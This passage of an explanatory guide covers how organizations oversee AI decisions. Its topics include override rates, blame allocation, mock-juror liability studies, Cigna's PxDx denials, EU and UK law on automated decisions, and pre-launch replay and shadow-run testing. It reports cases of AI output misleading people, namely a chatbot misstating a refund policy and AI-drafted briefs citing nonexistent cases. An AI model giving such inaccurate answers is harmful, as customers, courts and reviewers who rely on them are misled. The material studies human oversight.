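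- Unaided practice could preserve skill, but practicing on live cases has a cost. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight fewer patients per 100 before they had AI. Recorded cases with known answers avoid that loss.
- Requiring a reason only for overrides makes agreement the easier choice. Requiring one for both removes that incentive but takes time and invites stock phrases. Asking for reasons on a random share of cases would cost less.

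### What an override rate can show

Many organizations track how often reviewers override the AI. A rate near zero may mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is really checking. In an invented example, two teams each review 10,000 AI decisions and correctly override 50, or 0.5%. Each organization also plants 40 errors:

| | Attentive team | Inattentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 38 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
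| Real AI errors corrected | 50 | 50 |
| Estimated real AI errors | 53 | 500 |
| Estimated errors that get through | 3 | 450 |

The estimate comes from

$$\text{real AI errors} \approx \frac{\text{correct overrides}}{\text{share of planted errors caught}}$$

For the inattentive team, this is 50/0.10 = 500. With only 40 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 1,800. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the organization will underestimate how many real errors get through.

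Comparing reviewers can reveal a problem sooner. If the software assigns cases at random and one reviewer overrides the AI in 0.2% of her cases while her colleagues override it in 4% of theirs, the AI's quality can't explain the gap. Planted cases can then show whether she misses errors or her colleagues override too much.

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode the better AI on about 26% of applications. Accuracy fell from 85% to 74%, so roughly seven in ten of those overrides must have been wrong. With the weaker AI, they overrode 47% and about half were right. A minimum override rate would reward right and wrong overrides equally, and an inattentive reviewer could meet it by overriding cases at random.

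## Matching blame to what the reviewer can control

When an AI's error gets past a reviewer, managers tend to blame her, and sometimes they are right. But she may have had ten seconds for the case, or may never have seen it. Before deciding who is at fault, an organization has to separate four things that people call responsibility:

- doing the task, such as reading the mammogram or writing the reply;
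- having the authority to change the outcome;
- answering for the outcome, which means explaining it and accepting criticism or discipline if it was wrong;
- paying for any harm.

A doctor who works alone holds the first three and often the fourth. The five arrangements divide them up:

| Arrangement | Does the task | Can change the outcome | Should answer for an error | Usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
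| First-pass filter | AI on all cases, reviewer on those it keeps | Reviewer, but only on kept cases | Whoever set the threshold, for discards; reviewer, for the rest | Organization, or the person harmed if nobody discovers the miss |
| AI second reader | Reviewer and AI | Reviewer, and the arbiter if they disagree | Each person for her own reading; the program's managers for errors both readers make | Clinic or its insurer, sometimes the reader |
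| Parallel judgments | Reviewer and AI | Whoever wrote the combining rule | Reviewer for her answer, the rule's author for the combined one | Organization |
| Review of flags | AI searches, reviewer decides | Reviewer, but only on flagged cases | Reviewer for flagged cases, the AI's owner for the rest | Organization, or the user it wrongly penalized |
| Editing drafts | AI writes, editor corrects | Editor | Editor, formally for every word | Organization, sometimes the professional who signs |

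The last column is only a rough guide, because payment also depends on law, contracts and insurance. The fourth column matters more for design. A reviewer who sees only the cases an AI filter passes on can't answer for the others. An editor is formally responsible for every word, including the ones she had no time to check.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over the automated system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology.

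One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, and the indirect reading misled them. Plant managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Elish claims that the coverage left out the people who had limited the operators' choices, not that the operators were blameless.

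Rules can create the same effect, as they do in aviation. American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, although the autopilot does most of the flying. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made the wrong correction. The handover failed, but no certificate covers handovers, so officially the failure could only be the crew's. A vendor whose contract requires a person to check every output gets similar protection from blame.

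Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the press learned of the accidents only after months of investigation. An organization that investigates before it names anyone is therefore less likely to blame the wrong person. Elish's cases illustrate how blame can be misplaced but can't show how often that happens.

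### Can people oversee the tool at all?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents. One flaw it identifies is that the policies expect people to do checking that most research suggests they can't do. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release.

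Requiring checks that don't work also makes a bad tool look safe and moves the blame from the leaders who bought the tool to the staff who use it. Detroit police once arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green is pessimistic mainly because the reviewers' skills don't match the task. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

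But reviewers catch errors in some settings. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The London arbiters in the study by Warren and colleagues rejected about three-quarters of the AI's false flags, and the Taobao worker found the missing service fee that the AI had overlooked. These people didn't have to be better than the AI in general. The arbiters could look at earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use, and the worker checked the refund request. In the MIT experiment, people outperformed the AI when it was unsure, though not when it was confident. Green's mismatch is therefore most serious when a reviewer has only the information the AI had and is checking answers the AI was confident about.

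A named reviewer can be a real safeguard if she is competent at the task itself, has enough time, has information the AI lacked, and can change the result without being punished for it, but naming her does not ensure any of these conditions.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency must show that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it, and then get public approval. Green doesn't want to ban algorithms or remove people from every decision, but would accept mostly automated decisions when they need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. Green also argues that even perfect checking can't justify a tool that violates people's rights, so dividing the work differently wouldn't make it acceptable.

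### What mock jurors think of overruling the AI

A reviewer who expects blame for disagreeing with the AI has a reason to agree with it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues that suggests such a fear is realistic. More than 1,300 laypeople read about radiologists who had missed something on a scan and judged whether they were liable. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain:

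| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the same measure as elusion, applied to the cases the AI clears. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, so they are more forgiving toward a radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes.

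About 96% of the AI flags that the London arbiters overruled were false, but the jury in a real trial might hear about only one that was correct. A clinic that keeps count of its overruled flags could give jurors its own figure.

The order of work also affects blame. In a follow-up, 282 participants judged a case in which the AI found a bleed and the radiologist still missed it. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's flag already on it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. But when veterinary radiologists recorded their own answers first, overall accuracy hardly changed. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by adding a second reading and still miss as many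 bleeds. AJMC (2026) notes that the finding about blame may not predict real trials, and that nobody knows whether reading twice helps the radiologist's case when the AI misses the bleed.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

People other than jurors may also hold such a disagreement against a doctor. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) surveyed American and German laypeople and German physicians. German courts appoint physicians as the experts who largely decide malpractice cases. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor either followed or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors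 could have made the same decision.

The paper mainly compares accepting and rejecting each kind of advice, but a comparison of doctors who gave the same dose is more revealing. Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For a nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Having the AI on the doctor's side added 0.42 points either way. German physicians rated the nonstandard dose 6.07 with the AI's support and 5.31 against its advice. Yet all these averages are above the midpoint of 4, so disagreeing with the AI made a doctor look less reasonable without making them look unreasonable. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, but the American pattern matches the one in Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

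### Dividing blame between the person, the company and the AI

Laypeople sometimes blame the AI itself, which can't be held accountable or pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for accidents among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it, and the AI. Each participant judged two cases, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. They then explained to everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

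If a company is responsible for its AI, it should take on the AI's whole share of the blame. But in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, part of that share went to the victim or the user. Some of this is arithmetic, since everyone else's percentage grows when one party is removed. Correcting for this lowers the figure to 27%. One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, without the AI, the company's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%.

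Only a quarter of judgments blamed the AI to begin with, so the stronger kind of shift occurred in about 7% of all judgments. The cases (a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data) also weren't review workflows. Still, the shift resembles Elish's crumple zone, except that here the victim can be blamed too.

People can also divide blame and payment differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested stories in which a person and an AI swapped roles. In one, the AI told the person to make money, and the person decided to hack banks. The results fit an earlier finding that people blame a system less than a person or a company for the same decision.

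### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the American health insurer Cigna refuses to pay for certain tests. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," compares each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts the test. If the claim's diagnosis isn't on the list, a company doctor signs the denial. Internal records showed that doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

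That comes to about 100 hours of work across all the doctors. At one minute per claim, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours. According to former employees, the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Cigna (2023) later described PxDx as simple code-matching software rather than AI or an algorithm. The company said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays the vast majority of the claims it checks. It added that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients whose claims are denied pay nothing extra.

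These points are relevant to how much harm PxDx does, but they don't explain what a doctor can contribute in 1.2 seconds. If the matching is as simple as Cigna says, the doctor's signature adds no medical judgment to the decision.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld it. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how many denials were wrong, but it shows that a reviewer with time and information can catch a mistaken one. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would not be appealed.

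The most consequential decisions came before doctors signed the denial letters. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after officials estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Whoever approved that change did more to determine those outcomes than the doctors did.

Patients have sued, and Cigna (2025) denies breaking the law. In August 2026, the parties were still taking testimony (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026), and the court had not ruled on whether PxDx is legal. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six people then suing had never had their insurance claims go through PxDx, so even people who sue over an automated decision may not know whether they received one.

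### A practical test

Before holding a reviewer responsible for an outcome, an organization can ask five questions. The last column applies them to PxDx as ProPublica reported it, an account that Cigna disputes.

| Condition | Question | PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Can a careful person judge the case in the time available? | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Information shown | Does she see what the software lacked? | No patient records |
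| Power to overrule | Can she change a single case herself? | Doctors signed in batches |
| Consequences of overruling | Does disagreeing cost her time, pay or standing? | Monthly scorecards tracked speed |
| Owner of the threshold | Who chose the cut-off, and does that person answer for its errors? | The company chose the list, but a doctor's name was on the letter |

An organization can check whether its quota gives reviewers enough time by having a few experienced reviewers work through a sample without a deadline and comparing their pace with the quota. If they need 90 seconds per post and the quota is 120 posts an hour, each hour's quota takes three hours to review.

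The fourth question is harder to answer from a policy document, because the pressure against overruling is often informal. Debby Day, a doctor at Cigna, told ProPublica that her bosses cared more about speed than being right. An organization can look for such pressure by checking whether an override takes more steps than an approval, and whether reviewers who often overrule get worse ratings even when they are right.

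The fifth question applies even if the reviewer has everything she needs, because somebody has to be responsible for the cases she never sees. That person should be a named manager with the authority to change the threshold or switch the AI off.

If the answer to any of the first four questions is unsatisfactory, the organization should fix the problem or treat the decisions as automated. If it treats them as automated, whoever owns the threshold should answer for them. Van Terheyden's letter would then have carried the name of the person who put vitamin D tests on the list.

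## Meeting legal duties for human review

An organization can decide for itself who is responsible for an automated decision, but the law sometimes also requires a person to take part. The test under European data protection law is whether a person really made a particular decision. American court rules instead require a lawyer to make reasonable checks before signing for a set of documents, but don't require anyone to read each one.

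### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

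A company might try to avoid Article 22 by producing only a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The EU's highest court ruled on this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weighting secret and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal properly, since SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

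The judgment doesn't specify how strong the reliance must be. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the court based its ruling on the German court's description, in which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment also leaves open how the reasoning applies when one company both produces the score and makes the decision.

An organization that wants to know whether its staff judge cases independently of the score should look at low scores separately. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, of which 1,000 score below its cut-off. Staff reject 990 of those, and they also reject 1,800 of the other 9,000 for reasons of their own. They reject 99% of the low-scoring applicants, much like the lenders in the SCHUFA case, yet they agree with the score in only 82% of all cases, which could suggest independent judgment.

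The low scores may be right, so a high rate doesn't prove that nobody is thinking. European data protection regulators look at the review itself. Under their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had dismissed drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had.

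Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the plan. EDRi also reports that a draft of the national governments' first compromise text omitted the proposal. The governments agreed their position on the wider reform on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament expects to settle its own only in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until they agree.

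### The AI Act's duties, now postponed

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Ordinary customer support, content moderation and document review by law firms are generally not classed as high-risk.

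The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Requiring both people to agree guards against false matches but not missed ones.

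The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use the systems, called deployers in the Act, to assign human review to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the systems, keep their automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed as high-risk makes or helps make decisions about them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a whole model, so an employer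 could buy an unchanged hiring tool in 2029 without taking on these duties. The regulation also softened a training duty that already applies. Organizations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

The duty concerning automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer could set a quota that leaves reviewers only ten seconds to read a supplier's on-screen warning.

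### Platform complaints and the British rule

The Digital Services Act allows platforms to remove a post automatically but requires human involvement if a user complains. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, and the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. This wording does not require a person to judge every post afresh, so a platform could argue that an AI may draft the decisions while staff supervise. It is unclear how many cases a supervisor may approve at once before the supervision becomes nominal.

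The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement." The Act now bans such decisions only when they use sensitive data without a specific justification. The organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

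The Act doesn't define "meaningful" human involvement. In the version reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can add detail through regulations. A British employer can automate more than a German one, but it still has to know whether its reviewers are really deciding, because that determines whether it owes applicants the safeguards.

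### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. California's privacy regulations come closest. They require compliance from January 2027 and treat a system as automated unless a person knows how to interpret its output, analyzes that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A separate California law on health insurance already requires a licensed professional to make any denial on medical grounds and to consider the patient's own circumstances. A doctor who signs denials in batches without opening the records would not satisfy this requirement.

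Under Rule 26(g) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a request for documents certifies that it follows a reasonable inquiry. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or both. A lawyer can meet the duty of reasonable inquiry with a first-pass filter if there are good grounds for trusting it. LinkedIn's lawyers were under this duty in Schulte v. LinkedIn. Rule 11 imposes a similar duty on lawyers who sign court filings, but checking is much easier there because they have to check the dozens of cases cited in a brief rather than 200,000 documents.

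### Who paid for unchecked answers

| Case | Error | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) | Chatbot misstated the refund policy | The airline, C$812 |
| Wadsworth v. Walmart (2025) | Eight of nine cited cases didn't exist | The lawyer who drafted the filing, $3,000; two who signed it, $1,000 each |
| Lacey v. State Farm (2025) | About nine of 27 citations were wrong, and at least two cases didn't exist | Two law firms, about $31,000 |

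Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's web page, which said the discount was not available after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee acknowledged that the chatbot's words had been misleading. The airline in effect argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

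Nobody checked the chatbot's answer before Moffatt relied on it, so no reviewer could have prevented that error. The airline could have tested the chatbot against its own refund page, and it had a second chance when its employee recognized the mistake. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether a supplier was also at fault. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that a company would be unwise to count on a different result elsewhere.

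In Wadsworth, the lawyer who drafted the filing used his firm's AI platform, and two others let their names go on the document without reading it. Any of the three could have prevented the harm by looking up the cases. The court fined all three according to their roles and did not excuse the two who hadn't read the filing.

Lacey shows how an error can pass through several people. A lawyer at one firm used AI to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm without telling them that AI had been used. They put it into a brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. The court-appointed official who handled the dispute sanctioned the firms rather than the individual lawyers. He also refused the order they had requested, which hurt their client even though the client had no chance to catch the mistake.

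The AI suppliers paid nothing in these cases. They could have reduced such errors, for example by checking every citation against a database, but courts put the duty on whoever signs or publishes the answer. A company can try to recover its losses through its contract with the supplier. A new EU directive also makes it easier to sue suppliers over defective software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It might therefore help a patient if a faulty AI missed their cancer, but not a passenger who overpaid for a ticket.

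### Three designs under the rules

Suppose that the lender in the earlier example is choosing among three designs:

| Design | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection with appeal | Banned unless an exception applies, and the right to human intervention is needed as well | Generally allowed with notice and a right to human intervention |
| AI score with a human signature | Automated, unless the signer really decides | Automated, unless the signer's involvement is meaningful |
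| Human decision with AI advice | Outside Article 22 if the person really decides | Outside the rule if the person's involvement is meaningful |

In the EU, automatic rejection is lawful only under an exception, and an appeal is an additional safeguard. A common mistake is to think that the appeal is enough. The lender would probably argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but how far that argument goes is unsettled. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. A lender with 20 applications a day would find it harder to show that automation is necessary. An appeal process also leaves most errors uncorrected if few people use it, and Cigna expected few of its patients to appeal.

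The signature is the riskiest of the three designs. If a regulator finds that the signer merely approves scores, the lender has been making automated decisions, probably without an exception, proper notice or an appeal. It would have been better off admitting that the decisions were automatic. Instead of relying on a signature, the lender could have people properly review the 1,000 low-scoring applications, where review matters most. At ten minutes each, this would take 167 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000. The automatic approvals would still need an exception, but few applicants contest an approval.

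Having people decide with AI advice fits the data protection rules best. The AI Act will still apply, because it will cover systems that only assist in decisions, and it specifically mentions the risk of automation bias when AI makes recommendations. This design can also turn into the previous one without any change to the written procedure, for instance if the lender doubles its staff's quota.

Some other arrangements are harder to classify. When an employer's filter discards 900 of 1,000 applications, those 900 rejections are automated, even if a recruiter carefully reads the other 100. Parallel judgments can raise the same problem. If either the reviewer or the AI can reject an applicant, the reviewer cannot stop the AI from rejecting someone she would have accepted. When a clinic leaves low-risk mammograms unread, it is also unclear whether an all-clear "significantly affects" the woman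 who receives it. The regulation's examples are refusals, but a wrong all-clear can do more harm than a refused loan. If an all-clear counts as a significant effect, the stricter rule for health data applies, so the clinic should get legal advice before it stops reading those images.

### Records that show the review was real

Under the GDPR, an organization must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so missing records count against it, as they did against Uber. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the AI Act, reports that many organizations wrongly assume the vendor is responsible for keeping records. A vendor's log may show the AI's score, but it usually can't show what the reviewer did with it.

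For each decision, useful records include:

- the AI's answer, the software version and the threshold in force that day;
- what the reviewer could see, and which documents she opened;
- when she opened the case and when she decided;
- her decision, and her reason if she gave one;
- any appeal, who heard it and what changed.

The organization also needs records about the reviewers: their training, their written authority to overrule the AI, their quotas, and how often they overrule low and high scores. It should record who chose the threshold and why. No single record is conclusive. A reviewer may have been away while a case stayed open for ten minutes, and can paste the same reason into every file. The records are harder to fake in combination, particularly if the organization also has results from tests with planted errors.

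The records must also contain enough information to explain the result to the person affected. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's highest court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how their data led to the result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. A lender that buys scores should therefore make sure its contract lets it obtain such an explanation.

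The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, since Moffatt's case took 15 months from the chat to the decision. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and timing logs are personal data about reviewers as well as applicants. A reasonable compromise is to keep the record of each decision until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and to delete detailed screen activity sooner unless somebody has complained. The organization should tell reviewers what it records and why, since the logs can be used to show that a reviewer was careless or had too little time to be careful.

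## Testing a design before launch and auditing it in use

Good records also help an organization find out whether its design works. It can test the design in four steps, each of which puts more real cases at stake:

| Step | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The AI judges past cases with known answers | Accuracy, number of flags, a workable threshold | Reviewers' reactions, faults in live data feeds |
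| Shadow run | The AI judges live cases, but nobody acts on its answers | Broken feeds, changed inputs, cases the AI can't process | Reviewers' reactions, slow outcomes |
| Limited launch | Randomly chosen cases or reviewers get the new design | Changes in speed, overrides and errors | Rare harms, gradual loss of skill |
| Full use with audits | Everyone gets the design, and people check a random sample | Drift, errors in automated cases | Errors that the auditors also miss |

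### Replaying past cases

Replaying past cases through an AI system takes few resources and can prevent a bad launch. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a replay of 55,916 screenings from the Scottish region where GEMINI later took place. At the vendor's preset threshold, the AI flagged 47.7% of the women, while routine screening had called back 5.0%. The vendor then used part of the data to choose a new threshold, and the AI flagged 13.0% of the remaining women.

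A replay should include every type of equipment the organization uses. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) replayed 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With one threshold for all devices, the AI found almost as many cancers as the radiologists had, but it flagged 23.5% of mammograms from a Siemens device and only 5.0% of those from a Philips one. Of the 16 cancers that the radiologists had found and the AI missed, 12 were on Philips images, which made up a quarter of the mammograms.

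Separate thresholds cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the AI still missed 14 cancers, eight of them on Philips images. Blum and colleagues suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for AI. They tested the thresholds on the same mammograms they had used to choose them, so results in practice would probably be somewhat worse.

Like the screening simulations, a replay can't show how reviewers' behavior will change. A reviewer who starts getting three times as many flags may dismiss them faster.

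### Shadow runs

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. On past cases, the model scored a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't 90% of the time. In a shadow run at a Toronto children's hospital, this fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney.

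The main cause of the drop was the file format. The model was trained on JPEG images, while the new ones were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs brought the figure back up to about 85%, and a retrained model reached 91% in a second shadow run. The team had first suspected a change in patients, because the infants in the shadow run were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side raised the figure only to 51%. Doctors never saw the faulty predictions, so the failure harmed no patients.

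A shadow run can also expose a flaw in the replay. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside medical record systems, warns that researchers sometimes select past cases using information that isn't available when the model has to answer. For example, a hospital might test a model only on patients who stayed at least two days, although nobody knows on arrival which patients will stay that long.

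Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found that hospitals conduct shadow runs in widely different ways and that clear guidelines are lacking. An organization should therefore decide in advance how long its shadow run will last and which results would stop the launch.

### The shadow run at 12 London sites

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Google's AI judged mammograms from 9,266 women at two London screening services with 12 sites. Its answers had no effect on their care. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the researchers had set the thresholds using mammograms from about 2016. After roughly two weeks they found that the AI would have called back far more women than the first human reader did, so they reset the thresholds:

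| Call-back rate | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the expected number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual. The reset brought the first service just within the two-point limit, but at the second the AI's rate was still 5.3 points above the first reader's, so one reset may not be enough.

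The AI separated cancers from normal mammograms as well as it had in the replay, so it didn't need retraining, but the old thresholds no longer suited the services. The researchers attribute this to the eight-year gap, when the services acquired newer machines, human readers became more cautious about calling women back, and the mix of cases changed. The replay had already suggested that newer machines could cause a problem, since the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

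Call-back rates give a useful early signal because they are available before anyone knows who has cancer. About 120 mammograms would usually be enough to tell a rate of 12% from one of 5%, so a service could notice a gap that large within days. Smaller changes are harder to detect because the rates in London varied considerably from week to week.

The run was much too short to check accuracy for different groups of women. It included only 73 cancers, and the researchers estimate that such a check needs 150 to 200 cancers per group. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the cancer rate in this run it would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

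The project also found practical obstacles. The national screening software couldn't record the AI's answers automatically, and it required a reason for each call-back, which the AI didn't supply. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still used paper to move cases from one reader to the next.

### What went wrong in GEMINI

In GEMINI, staff acted on some of the AI's flags, and the study ran into faults that a replay could not have shown. Images from 4,992 women, or 29%, never reached the AI because an error in old software ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. Two people still read these women's mammograms as usual, but at the study's rate of about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, the AI might have found four or five more cancers in this group. A service can detect such a fault quickly by comparing the number of women screened each day with the number of results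 from the AI.

10.4% of examinations fell outside the AI's scope, compared with 3.9% in the earlier replay from the same region, which used an older version of the AI. A manager who relied on the replay would have planned for too few human second readers.

The vendor recommended recalibrating the AI before the study began, but de Vries and colleagues could not do so because of time and governance constraints. They used thresholds from the replay, and the AI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% earlier. They also paused changes to the mammography machines during the study, which a permanent service can't do indefinitely. A launch plan should therefore include time for recalibration and name the people who must approve it.

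### Limited launch

Comparing results before and after a launch can be misleading. At the first London service, the human reader's call-back rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7% between the two periods, although readers never saw the AI's answers. If they had been using the AI, a manager might have blamed it for the increase. With random assignment, both groups are exposed to the same changes in cases and staffing, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the design.

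An organization can randomly assign either cases or reviewers to each design. Assigning cases is simpler and works well when the AI acts alone. But if a reviewer switches between cases with and without AI, habits from one kind can affect how they handle the other. Alibaba avoided this at Taobao by assigning workers, which also let it measure the effect on their other chats. A department with only ten reviewers could have its teams switch designs in randomly chosen weeks, so that one unusually fast person doesn't decide the result.

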